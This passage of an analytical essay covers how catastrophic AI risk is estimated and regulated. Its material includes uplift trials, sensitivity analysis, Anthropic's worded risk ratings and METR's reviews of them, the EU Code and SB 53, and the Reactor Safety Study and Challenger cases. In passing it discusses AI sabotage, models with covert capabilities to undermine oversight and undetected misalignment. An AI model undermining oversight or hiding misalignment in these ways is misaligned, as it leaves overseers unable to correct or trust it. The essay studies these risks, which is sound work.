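Correcting one input may not change the overall estimate much. After learning the trial's results, the forecasters lowered their median probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 only from 0.3% to 0.2%, and 30 of the 65 who answered again didn't change their forecast. This is reasonable, since the question also covered laboratory accidents and attacks by people with more training than the trial's novices.

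The estimate also depends on the type of trial. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it on biology tasks done at a computer, with a 95% range from 2.63 to 6.87. Using that ratio for laboratory work would make the input five times as high as the one Hong and colleagues measured.

### When a trial result is out of date

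In reflections published by METR (2026), one of the researchers behind the laboratory trial notes that four new frontier models came out while it was running. The researcher also warns that trials may underestimate what AI can do in real use, because participants can be slow to learn how to use it and other people may need months to build useful tools around it. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, read the participants' conversations with the AI models and found that the advice was often wrong. 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes, so a repeat of the trial could find more uplift.

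A trial on hacking went out of date even faster. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, written for the research organisation RAND, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave 157 people hacking challenges between September 2025 and January 2026, half of them with AI tools. On the easiest series of challenges, AI raised novices' completion rate by 18 percentage points. Most of the differences were not statistically significant, and almost nobody finished the harder series with or without AI.

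By the time RAND published these results on 28 May 2026, AI agents could do the work themselves. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) found that agents available in April 2026 solved each of the same challenges in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, and that the person instructing them needed no knowledge of hacking. A risk model that assumed novices would fail at the harder challenges was therefore already wrong when RAND published the evidence for that assumption.

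To catch such changes, Jackson and colleagues recommend keeping a list of a risk model's assumptions, with the evidence for each and how confident analysts are in it. Analysts should then revise the model when something undermines an assumption, such as the release of a much more capable AI model or a new kind of attack, instead of waiting for a fixed date. For the hacking challenges, analysts could have agreed to re-estimate novices' success rate as soon as any public AI system completed a challenge that fewer than 5% of novices had finished. That trigger would have required a revision in April 2026.

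A trigger shows that an input needs replacing but not what the new value should be. The challenges had no defenders to notice and respond to an attack, so the agents' success rate against real companies may be far lower. Cheap agents could also change the other factors in SaferAI's cyber study, such as the number of attackers.

Comparing a new AI model with an older one may help trials keep up with new releases. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to use either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. On a programming task, people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because everyone uses AI, this design still works when nobody can find participants who are used to working without it. However, it can't show the total uplift from AI, which may be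 large even if each release adds little.

### Finding the inputs that matter

The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, so analysts need to know which inputs are worth testing. They can use sensitivity analysis, changing one input at a time and recording how much the total changes. In this invented example, 50 criminal groups each make four attacks a year, 5% of the attacks succeed, and each success does $10 million of damage, for a total of $100 million a year. The $10 million consists of $9 million in recovery costs and an average of $1 million in ransom, because 20% of victims pay $5 million.

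| Input | Plausible range | Expected yearly damage | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 2% to 20% | $40 million to $400 million | 10 |
| Number of criminal groups | 40 to 80 | $80 million to $160 million | 2 |
| Share of victims who pay | 10% to 40% | $95 million to $110 million | 1.16 |

The share of victims who pay is uncertain by a factor of four, but varying it across that range changes the total by only 16%, so a better survey of victims would waste money here. A trial that narrowed the success rate to between 4% and 8% would shrink the range of the total from a factor of ten to a factor of two.

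The result depends on the ranges the analyst chooses. If she had been overconfident and put the success rate between 4% and 6%, the total would have varied by a factor of only 1.5, and the number of groups would have looked like the most important input. Sensitivity analysis also can't reveal a missing input, because the analyst can only vary inputs that are in the model.

Another weakness of changing one input at a time is that the damage attributed to each input can depend on the order of the changes, because inputs can reinforce one another. Suppose AI triples the success rate of attacks and doubles their number, so that yearly damage rises from $100 million to $600 million. If the analyst changes the success rate first, the higher success rate adds $200 million and the extra attacks add $300 million. In the opposite order, the extra attacks add $100 million and the higher success rate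 adds $400 million.

Shapley values solve this by averaging an input's contribution over every possible order. The Shapley value of the success rate is (200 + 400) / 2, or $300 million, and that of the number of attacks is (300 + 100) / 2, or $200 million. The two values add up to the full $500 million increase. Ten inputs have more than 3.6 million possible orders, so analysts often have a computer sample some of them.

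Jackson and colleagues suggest checking whether different experts' estimates rank the inputs in the same order. If another expert thinks that AI will double the success rate and triple the number of attacks, the two Shapley values swap places. A company deciding whether to spend money on stopping attacks or on deterring attackers then has no clear answer. A stable ranking would be more useful, but it would show only that the model is consistent. Experts who have read the same reports, or five personas of one AI model, may well produce the same ranking and all be wrong.

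### Two risk models that agree on the ranking

Another check is to have several teams build risk models separately. If their results differ, the teams can trace the gap to particular assumptions and see which matter most. If the results agree, Jackson and colleagues think decision-makers can have more confidence in them. They also think a risk model can be good enough for one purpose and inadequate for another. One that ranks safeguards correctly can be used to choose between them, but declaring an AI model safe requires the developer to defend an upper limit on the risk.

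Take two invented risk models of the damage that criminals would do with a new AI system.

| | Simple model | Detailed model |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly damage without safeguards | $50 million | $500 million |
| Damage prevented by a misuse filter | $20 million | $150 million |
| Damage prevented by identity checks on users | $10 million | $100 million |
| Damage prevented by better backups for victims | $5 million | $25 million |

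Both models rank the filter first, which is enough to choose it if the safeguards cost the same and the developer has already decided to buy one. But the ranking doesn't show whether the filter is worth buying. At a cost of $30 million a year, the filter would lose money according to the simple model and save $120 million according to the detailed one. Jackson and colleagues' distinction is therefore right, but a ranking is enough for fewer decisions than it seems.

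The ranking doesn't help decide whether the system is safe to release. If a regulator's limit is $200 million a year, the system passes under the simple model but fails under the detailed one. Jackson and colleagues suggest averaging several models, as weather forecasters do when they give more weight to the models that have predicted best. There are no past predictions to set the weights for catastrophes, so the average would depend on someone's opinion of each model. The developer would have to show why the detailed model's estimate is too high. Even if both estimates were under the limit, the models might have left out the same scenarios.

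Both models can also rank the safeguards wrongly because they share a false assumption. Suppose both teams assumed that criminals can get this level of help only from the developer's own system, but a similar AI model is free to download. Nine in ten of the criminals whom the filter or the identity checks would have stopped switch to it. The filter then prevents $2 million of damage in the simple model and $15 million in the detailed one, and the identity checks prevent $1 million and $10 million. Backups work whatever tool the criminals use, so they still prevent $5 million and $25 million, which makes them the best safeguard, although both models had ranked them last.

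Agreement between models is stronger evidence when the models are more independent. Suppose two models each have a 60% chance of identifying the best of three safeguards and a 20% chance of picking each of the others. If their errors are independent, both are right 36% of the time and both pick the same wrong safeguard 8% of the time. They therefore agree 44% of the time, and are right in 82% of those cases. If they share all their assumptions, they always agree but are right only 60% of the time.

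Teams should therefore finish their models before they discuss them with each other. When Parry and colleagues surveyed their forecasters again, the forecasts of an outbreak were much closer together, but by then the forecasters had seen one another's answers as well as the trial's results. Nobody can tell how much of the new agreement came from the evidence. Once the models are finished, the teams can exchange their lists of assumptions, change each shared assumption in both models and check whether the ranking stays the same. This would have exposed the mistake about the downloadable AI model, provided that at least one team had written the assumption down.

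## Ratings in words in company risk reports

An analyst who can't test a number could leave it out and call the risk "low". Anthropic does this for the most serious harms its AI models might cause. In its February 2026 risk report, it rated the risk of catastrophe from automated research as "very low". It rated sabotage by an AI model, and the use of AI to make known chemical or biological weapons, as "very low but not negligible". It rated the use of AI to make novel chemical or biological weapons as "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty".

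These ratings are claims about how likely a catastrophe is, and they need as much evidence as a forecast of 0.47% does, even though they look more modest.

### What "very low" leaves open

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August edition, Mowshowitz doubts that "very low", "low" and "medium" have any strict definition. Strict definitions matter more for catastrophes than for ordinary risks. If an event would kill a tenth of the world's population, about 800 million people, a 1% probability means 8 million expected deaths and a 0.001% probability means 8,000. Many people would call both probabilities very low, but a government should spend far more on prevention if the probability is 1%.

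The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, publishes a range of probabilities for each of its likelihood phrases and rates confidence in the evidence on a separate scale. Readers can then distinguish an outcome that many good studies show to be unlikely from one that only looks unlikely because there are few studies. Very different risks can still get the same rating if they fall within one range, as they can with the likelihood bands of Wisakanto and colleagues.

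Anthropic's February rating for novel weapons separates likelihood from confidence, but its other three ratings don't. The size of the harm is also vague, because Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense rather than in any legal sense with a fixed number of deaths or dollars.

Mistakes in ratings are hard to spot when the ratings aren't defined. In the February report, Anthropic calls the risk from automated research "low", then "very low" two pages later. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected "low" to "very low" in the summary of the Claude Mythos 5 system card, its published document about the model's tests, to match a later section. If the two passages had given 1% and 0.1%, the contradiction would have been obvious.

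A risk can also rise without its rating changing. Anthropic wrote that Claude Sonnet 5 "poses very low alignment risk, though higher than for previous Sonnet models". Alignment risk is the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions. The comparison is useful, but a reader can't tell whether the risk rose by a tenth or tenfold, or how many more such increases would move it out of the "very low" category.

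### The evidence for the February rating

Automated research by AI models could speed up science so much that one country gains a decisive advantage, or that models with dangerous goals use new technology against people. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low because Claude Opus 4.6, its best model at the time, couldn't do all of the research in any key field by itself. Anthropic used AI research as an early indicator for the other fields.

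The test results gave this argument limited support. Opus 4.6 solved about 21 of 45 hard software problems, which suggested a limit. But it did so well on most of one internal set of AI research tasks that the set could no longer measure improvement. On another set it scored 0.613, and Anthropic had planned to conclude that a model fell short of an entry-level researcher only if it scored below 0.6. Anthropic also found that its models were improving at a fairly steady rate, but had low confidence in that finding.

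The argument therefore depended mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. Anthropic reported that none of them thought Opus 4.6 could more likely than not replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better supporting software. The main gaps they saw were that the model couldn't manage vague, week-long tasks alone and didn't know enough about the company to set priorities.

### What METR found

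In May 2026, METR published a review concluding that the evidence in Anthropic's risk report was inadequate to establish the rating. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which was updated for changes METR expected Anthropic to make, examines the survey in detail.

The biggest problem was that the lowest probability staff could select was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who thought the chance was 45% had to give the same answer as someone who thought it was one in a million. If there were a hypothetical 10% chance of catastrophe given a model that can replace researchers, an answer of "<50%" would show only that the risk is below 5%. To show that the risk is below 0.1%, staff would have to put the chance that the model has this ability below 1%. METR recommended adding a "<1%" option or letting people enter any percentage.

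The answers were also less unanimous than they looked. Five of the 16 respondents at first chose something other than the lowest option. Anthropic contacted them and said that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the question, but Anthropic counted that person among those who thought the model fell short. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five. But Anthropic contacted only the people whose answers implied a higher risk, so the follow-up could only move the result towards lower risk.

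METR also thought the survey's wording might have influenced the answers. Staff read at the start that the survey was a main input for "ruling out or in" a higher safety level, and the key question came under a heading about abilities "that we don't expect to see". In an earlier METR trial, software developers had misjudged how much AI affected their own work, so METR doubted that Anthropic's staff could estimate such effects accurately, especially for a model they had hardly used.

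Even a perfect survey would have left a gap in the argument, because progress could become dangerously fast without full automation. For example, AI might run all the experiments and write all the code while people still choose the research direction. METR also wanted Anthropic to argue explicitly that AI research would be automated before research in other dangerous fields. METR thought this was probably true, but Anthropic had assumed it.

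METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mostly because of evidence from outside the report. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and the public had used the model for months without anyone credibly reporting that it had automated a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed with the rating if it had relied on the original report alone.

Most of those months of public use came after Anthropic had published the rating, so they couldn't have justified it at the time. Waiting for such evidence also works poorly for new models. By the time METR published its review, Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover. METR (2026) had reasoned similarly in March when reviewing Anthropic's case on sabotage. It agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but found several of the supporting claims weak and said it would have been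 less confident without weeks of public use free of major incidents.

METR reviewed the research rating and expected Anthropic to make two changes in response. Anthropic would state that a respondent had never directly answered the key question, and it would add the word "modest" to the description of the software improvements that staff were asked to imagine. These changes would make the account of the survey more accurate but would not strengthen the evidence for the rating.

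### The August rating

In August, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic later said the new rating "reflects our increased uncertainty" after disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests.

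According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic thought its arguments still pointed to "very low" but chose "low" because it was less sure of them. This is reasonable, since when a risk estimate is very small, a greater chance that the argument behind it is wrong usually raises the estimate. But the new rating doesn't show whether Anthropic had found more danger or had lost confidence in its evidence. A regulator would respond to the first with stricter safeguards and to the second with better tests. The IPCC's separate scales for likelihood and confidence would have made the difference clear.

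The rating has stayed at "low" since then. Anthropic repeated it for Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and Help Net Security reported the same rating for Mythos 5.2 in November. Readers can't tell from the rating alone whether the two models posed the same risk.

Anthropic also revised an earlier rating. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for these chats for eleven months, and that the company downgraded a safety verdict from February. Mowshowitz describes the change as one from "very low" to "low". The February rating was based on the assumption that safeguards were working, and giving the rating in words instead of a number did not prevent that error.

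### A sum of products, rated in words

The August report has a more explicit structure than the February one. Anthropic sets out eight main claims about misalignment, which is its term for when a model's internal reasoning is unethical or goes against its intended values in a way that could affect what it does. The total risk from misalignment that nobody caused on purpose is a sum of three parts:

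risk = known misalignment + unknown pervasive misalignment + unknown context-dependent misalignment

Pervasive misalignment affects a model's behaviour in a wide range of situations, so testers would probably notice it. Context-dependent misalignment appears only in narrow circumstances that tests might miss. Each part is in turn a product:

probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards don't prevent

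Mowshowitz points out that the formula is true by definition, and he doubts that anyone can measure its terms. It is still useful because it forces Anthropic to address types of misalignment it hasn't found and lets critics challenge one term at a time.

Some conclusions follow without any numbers. The total risk can't be smaller than its largest part. Anthropic rated the risk from deliberately caused misalignment as "low", and Mowshowitz notes that this alone means the overall rating can't be "very low". Safeguards can't increase the harm they are meant to prevent, so if expected harm is low before safeguards, it is still low after them.

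Little else follows from the ratings. Three low risks can add up to a total risk that isn't low, and a very small probability can still mean a large expected harm if the harm would be enormous. The next table shows how far two readers could disagree while both accepting Anthropic's ratings. All the percentages are invented, and harm is measured as a share of one full catastrophe.

| Term | Anthropic's rating | Relaxed reader | Worried reader |
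|---|---|---|---|
| Known: expected harm | Low | 0.01% | 1% |
| Known: share not prevented | Likely to be mitigated | 10% | 30% |
| Unknown pervasive: probability | Very unlikely | 0.1% | 5% |
| Unknown pervasive: harm if it occurs | None | 10% | 100% |
| Unknown pervasive: share not prevented | Somewhat likely to be mitigated | 30% | 40% |
| Unknown context-dependent: expected harm | Low | 0.01% | 1% |
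| Unknown context-dependent: share not prevented | Likely to be mitigated | 10% | 30% |
| **Total** | **Low** | **0.005%** | **2.6%** |

The totals differ by a factor of 520. More than half of each total comes from unknown pervasive misalignment, the part for which Anthropic did not rate the harm. If the relaxed reader changed that one entry from 10% to 100%, her total would rise more than sixfold.

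Anthropic could narrow this gap without exact values. If it could defend the worried reader's figures as upper limits, it could state that the risk of a catastrophe is at most 2.6%. Without values or limits, the formula shows how the claims fit together but not how large the risk is.

The terms also depend on one another. Anthropic's first claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight without leaving evidence. This claim isn't a term in the formula, but several ratings depend on it because Anthropic treats a lack of evidence of severe misalignment as a sign that its models aren't severely misaligned. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

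Suppose there is a 90% chance that the first claim is true and the relaxed reader's figures are right, and a 10% chance that it is false and the worried reader's are right. The total is then

0.9 × 0.005% + 0.1 × 2.6% ≈ 0.26%

or about fifty times the relaxed reader's figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility that the first claim is false. "Unlikely" could easily mean a 10% chance, so the rating of that one claim matters more than all the others in this example.

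### Safety cases and their reviewers

The August argument resembles a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Developers write a safety case to support a conclusion they already have in mind, whereas a risk estimate can turn out high or low. A developer might argue that the yearly risk of some harm is below one in 10,000 and use a risk model as part of the evidence. The developer might also need no estimate, for instance if it can show that an AI model cannot carry out a step that every version of an attack requires.

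Reviewers have to check whether the claims behind a rating are true, whether they together support the conclusion, and how the conclusion changes if one of them is false. METR graded the main claims in the February report separately for the quality of the reasoning, the adequacy of the information and whether METR agreed. This is sensible because a single verdict of "agree" would have hidden METR's view that the evidence was inadequate. METR agreed with the overall rating but was uncertain about one of the claims supporting it, that a model's inability to fully automate research is enough to make the risk low.

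The value of a review also depends on what the reviewers can see and publish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report, and the company had the right to veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the three METR reviewers did not change their conclusions. The company had the same right over METR's review of the February report. Because of the veto, readers can't know whether a harsher review would have been published.

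### The charge of hidden confidence

Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that companies that avoid numbers still make confident claims. Their essay appeared in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns about the dangers of superintelligent AI, but represents only their own views. They examined the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, in versions from December 2023 to March 2025. None of the five stated how much remaining risk it would accept or described a process for estimating probabilities.

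A framework tells a company what to do when it detects a dangerous ability. Collman and colleagues want to know the chance that the company fails to anticipate the ability, fails to detect it or has no adequate safeguard for it. A company that doesn't ask these questions is acting as though the answers were close to zero. Suppose they are 5%, 10% and 10%, and the failures are independent. The chance that at least one of them happens is then

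1 − 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 23%

A test can miss an ability that a model has, and Collman and colleagues point to phrases that hide this possibility. For example, Google DeepMind promised to review a safety case for each critical capability level that a model "has reached". Collman and colleagues add "we believe" before those words.

Collman and colleagues also found a contradiction in Anthropic's framework. The company promised to make a compelling case that it had not left out any threat that posed a substantial risk, but it left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because it didn't yet understand that danger well enough. They argue that not understanding a risk is no reason to treat it as small, though they would accept a well-supported claim that the risk of catastrophe from persuasion is below some percentage.

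Anthropic's August report addresses part of this criticism. It includes terms for undetected misalignment and for harm that safeguards fail to prevent, and a section on whether models might have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes. But it gives no probabilities for these terms, so the main criticism still applies.

Collman and colleagues want companies to put a number on their uncertainty "even if that number is itself a guess", and to update it as they learn more. They expect critics to attack these numbers and consider that an advantage. They also expect honest numbers to show that the risk is unacceptable, because they believe superintelligent AI would most likely lead to disaster. A company that disagrees could just as easily publish a guess of 0.01%. The guess would commit the company to a claim that others can criticise, but it would be no better supported than a rating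 of "very low".

### The case for words

In February, Anthropic wrote that the probabilities of harm from automated research "are difficult to assess", and that it had no consensus on a specific likelihood. If its staff disagreed by a factor of a hundred, publishing their average would have falsely implied that they agreed. A company can sometimes report its view of a risk more honestly with a rating in words, and the reasons explained, than with such an average.

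METR's review partly supports this defence. METR found the weaknesses in the February argument by reading the survey and asking questions about it, and it could have done the same if the rating had been 0.1%. If Anthropic had published 0.1% without the survey, critics would have had a precise claim to dispute but much less evidence to examine.

However, the defence applies only if outsiders can see the reasoning. Readers of the February report could learn that the survey used a 50% threshold, but METR had to get the questions from Anthropic before it could criticise their wording. The survey also shows that a weak inference can be harder to notice when risk is rated in words. Staff answers of "below 50%" were evidence for "unlikely", which sounds close to "very low", but they would have been much harder to present as support for a risk of 0.1%.

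A company that can't agree on one figure could publish a range instead, such as 0.01% to 1%, and state how confident it is in the evidence. If that is too difficult, it can at least attach a measurable threshold to its rating. Anthropic did this for automated research in August by treating a doubling of the pace of AI progress due to AI automation as an early warning. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which Anthropic gave it extensive internal data, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed that threshold by July. Both organisations gave the risk the same rating, so their disagreement would not have come to light without a threshold specific enough to check.

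## How regulators use risk estimates and how weak ones mislead them

METR could dispute Anthropic's view of automated research because Anthropic had chosen a threshold that outsiders could measure. Rules in Europe and the United States now require the largest developers to assess catastrophic risks, but they mostly let the companies choose their own thresholds. None of these rules sets a maximum probability for an AI catastrophe, whereas aviation rules set one for the loss of an aircraft.

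### What the EU Code requires

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose AI models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* gives them a voluntary way to comply. Signatories must examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour.

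Measure 3.3 of the Code requires signatories to model each risk by specifying the pathways through which it could lead to harm. Measure 3.4 then requires them to estimate the probability and severity of the harm, in numbers, bands or words. The Code's examples are a score such as "moderate" or "critical", a pair of ratings such as "unlikely" and "high", and a range of percentages combined with a range of damage in euros. One company could therefore report a 1–3% chance of €1–5 billion in damage while another reported "moderate", and both formats would be permitted.

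Under Measure 4.1, the company decides whether the risk is acceptable. For each of the four risks, it defines measurable tiers based on what an AI model can do, and it may add risk estimates to them. It also has to leave a safety margin for safeguards that attackers might get round, for tests that fail to bring out a model's full abilities, and for how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. The company must take its risk estimates into account, but it chooses the acceptable level of risk and the size of the margin itself.

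Both the modelling and the estimate must use methods that are at least "state of the art". The Code's glossary defines this as the forefront of research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice", and best practice as what providers accept as the best way to assess and reduce risk. Neither definition names a method, so a company could make a case for SaferAI's numerical trees, the bands of Wisakanto and colleagues or a panel of experts. This vagueness has an advantage, because if the Code had prescribed a method in 2025, that method might already be out of date. Signatories must also be able to justify their choice of method if the regulator asks.

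The Code requires one forecast that people will be able to check. Each signatory must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far, and explain its assumptions. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution. Many of these dates will pass within a few years, so the regulator could score the forecasts and learn which companies tend to underestimate their own progress.

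The European Commission's AI Office began enforcing the AI Act on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the office can request documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, require companies to reduce a risk, and fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Mätzler reports that it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers whose models pose systemic risk (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

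These powers are less useful if each company measures something different. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the AI Office enforces definitions it has little power over, such as what counts as a conclusive evaluation. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make companies' choices visible without dictating them. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* describes the same problem for biological risk, where evaluations are hard to compare because methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. With a taxonomy, the AI Office could see why two estimates differ, but it would still need a common baseline to compare them.

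### Rules in California, New York and Washington

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that an AI model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft.

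The law specifies the size of the harm but not its probability. "Foreseeable and material" could describe a yearly chance of 5% or of 0.01%. Because the harm must come from a single incident, the law may also exclude some very costly harms. If criminals use an AI model to steal $2 million from each of 1,000 companies, the losses total $2 billion, but a court might treat the thefts as 1,000 separate incidents.

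SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and to publish a summary of their assessment when they release a new model. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about such risks. This rule may encourage companies to avoid numbers, because "below 0.1%" is easier to prove misleading than "low". However, the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, which should protect a company that honestly explains how it reached its figure.

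The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have gone further by barring developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or of $1 billion in damage. Courts would have had to decide how large a risk is unreasonable, and both sides would probably have presented risk estimates. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after she and legislators agreed on amendments that dropped the ban and brought the text close to SB 53. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

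At the federal level, the commitments are voluntary. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed with the White House to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Until the standards exist, an auditor can check whether a company followed its own procedure for estimating risk, but has no common standard for judging the procedure itself.

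### The Reactor Safety Study

Half a century ago, nuclear regulators had to decide how far to trust calculated risks. In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission asked Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate the risk to the public from commercial reactors. No accident at one of these plants had ever harmed the public, so he could not estimate the risk by counting past cases. His Reactor Safety Study took about 60 people three years and cost around $4 million.

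The team examined two plants in detail, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. It drew event trees and fault trees for each, took failure rates for parts such as pumps and valves from industrial records, and estimated how often operators would make mistakes. It then calculated how much radioactive material would escape, where the wind would carry it and how many people it would kill. The team estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, and expected most melts to harm few people or none. It extended its results to the 100 reactors it expected the country to have by about 1980.

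The executive summary compared these results with everyday dangers.

| Cause of death | Yearly risk to an average American |
|---|---|
| Motor vehicles | 1 in 4,000 |
| Air travel | 1 in 100,000 |
| Lightning | 1 in 2 million |
| Accidents at 100 reactors | 1 in 5 billion |

It also estimated that an accident at one of the 100 reactors would kill 1,000 people once in a million years, about as often as a meteorite would.

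The comparisons were misleading. The reactor figures included only people who would die soon after an accident. For the worst accident it considered, the study estimated 3,300 early deaths and another 1,500 cancer deaths a year, or 45,000 over about 30 years, so counting only early deaths leaves out more than 90% of the total. The reactor figures also came from a risk model that excluded sabotage, while those for cars and lightning came from death records.

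The study also dealt crudely with linked failures. Suppose two pumps each fail once in 1,000 demands. They fail together once in a million demands if their failures are independent, and once in 1,000 if they always fail together. When the team didn't know how strong the link was, it took the geometric mean of these two limits, about once in 32,000 in this example. That figure is a convenient compromise that isn't based on any evidence about the pumps.

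In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis reported on the study to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Atomic Energy Commission's successor as regulator. The group couldn't tell whether the study's estimate for core melts was too high or too low, but it was "certain that the error bands are understated". The study had claimed to be accurate to within a factor of five for probabilities and four for consequences. The group blamed poor data and poor statistics, among other things, and found that the executive summary described the report badly and lent itself to misuse. But it considered fault trees and event trees sound and wanted the commission to use them more.

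In January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer considered the study's estimate of overall risk reliable. Ten weeks later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The instruments misled the operators, who cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted.

The Three Mile Island accident was evidence against the study's overall estimate of a 1 in 20,000 chance of a core melt per reactor-year. American commercial reactors had run for roughly 450 reactor-years by then, so the estimate implied only about a 2% chance that a core would have melted. At the top of the study's own range, five times higher, the chance was about 11%, so a single accident couldn't show how wrong the estimate was. The study's ranking of dangers was more useful than its overall estimate. It had found that small leaks and operators'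 mistakes contributed more to the risk than the huge pipe breaks that regulators had concentrated on, and Three Mile Island began with a small leak that operators' mistakes made serious.

After the accident, official inquiries recommended wider use of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). In 1986 the commission set a goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of sudden death from other accidents. In 1988 it asked every operator to search its own plants for weaknesses. Its study of five plants, published in 1990, used expert panels and reported uncertainty much more fully. A 1995 policy extended PRA to all regulatory matters where the data and methods could support it, to complement the existing engineering rules.

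Regulators took twenty years to get from the Reactor Safety Study to that policy, and the same reactors were running for most of that time. AI developers replace their models within months, so regulators will have much less time to correct a method before the technology changes.

### Two estimates for the Space Shuttle

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated, examined NASA's risk estimates in an appendix to the commission's report. Working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that the managers' figure meant NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

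Estimates for the main engines alone varied just as much. NASA's management gave 1 in 100,000, the manufacturer's engineers 1 in 10,000, engineers at NASA's Marshall centre 1 in 300, and an independent consultant 1 or 2 in 100. The booster rockets had a reference class, as 121 of about 2,900 earlier solid-fuel rockets had failed, or 1 in 24. A range safety official adjusted this rate for NASA's greater care and estimated between 1 in 50 and 1 in 100. NASA objected that a crewed vehicle has such reliable parts that its chance of success is "necessarily very close to 1.0". This argument treats the shuttle's need for reliability as evidence that it was reliable.

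NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or 1 in 68. It later estimated that the risk of losing the shuttle on the flights just before the Challenger accident had been about 1 in 10, so even the engineers had probably been too optimistic.

### Missing ranges and missing scenarios

Summaries of an estimate often leave out its range. The Reactor Safety Study gave ranges, but its best-known table had none. In public debate, people already quote AI estimates such as 0.47% or 25% without their ranges. There is no documented case of a regulator approving or blocking an AI model because of a number without its range, so it is still a prediction that such omissions will mislead AI regulators.

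Whether an AI model meets a regulator's risk limit could depend on which figure its developer reports, the median or the average. SaferAI's ransomware estimate has a 90% range of $8.8 million to $1.75 billion a year. If the distribution is roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, its median is about $124 million and its average about $450 million. With a limit of $200 million a year, the model would pass if the developer reported the median and fail if it reported the average. An official who received only one of these figures wouldn't know that the other would have reversed the result.

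Officials may also mistake a partial estimate for a total. The "1 in 5 billion" estimate for reactors left out sabotage, and SaferAI's cyber study covers only nine scenarios. No regulator is known to have made this mistake, but the European Commission's Code makes it tempting. Measure 4.1 requires signatories to judge whether the *overall* systemic risk is acceptable, and the obvious way to do that is to add up the estimates for the scenarios that someone has modelled.

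### Comparing unlike estimates

The Forecasting Research Institute has already made this error with AI by comparing Amodei's 25% estimate with experts' forecasts of a different event. The Reactor Safety Study had earlier made much the same error by comparing early deaths from reactors with all deaths from cars.

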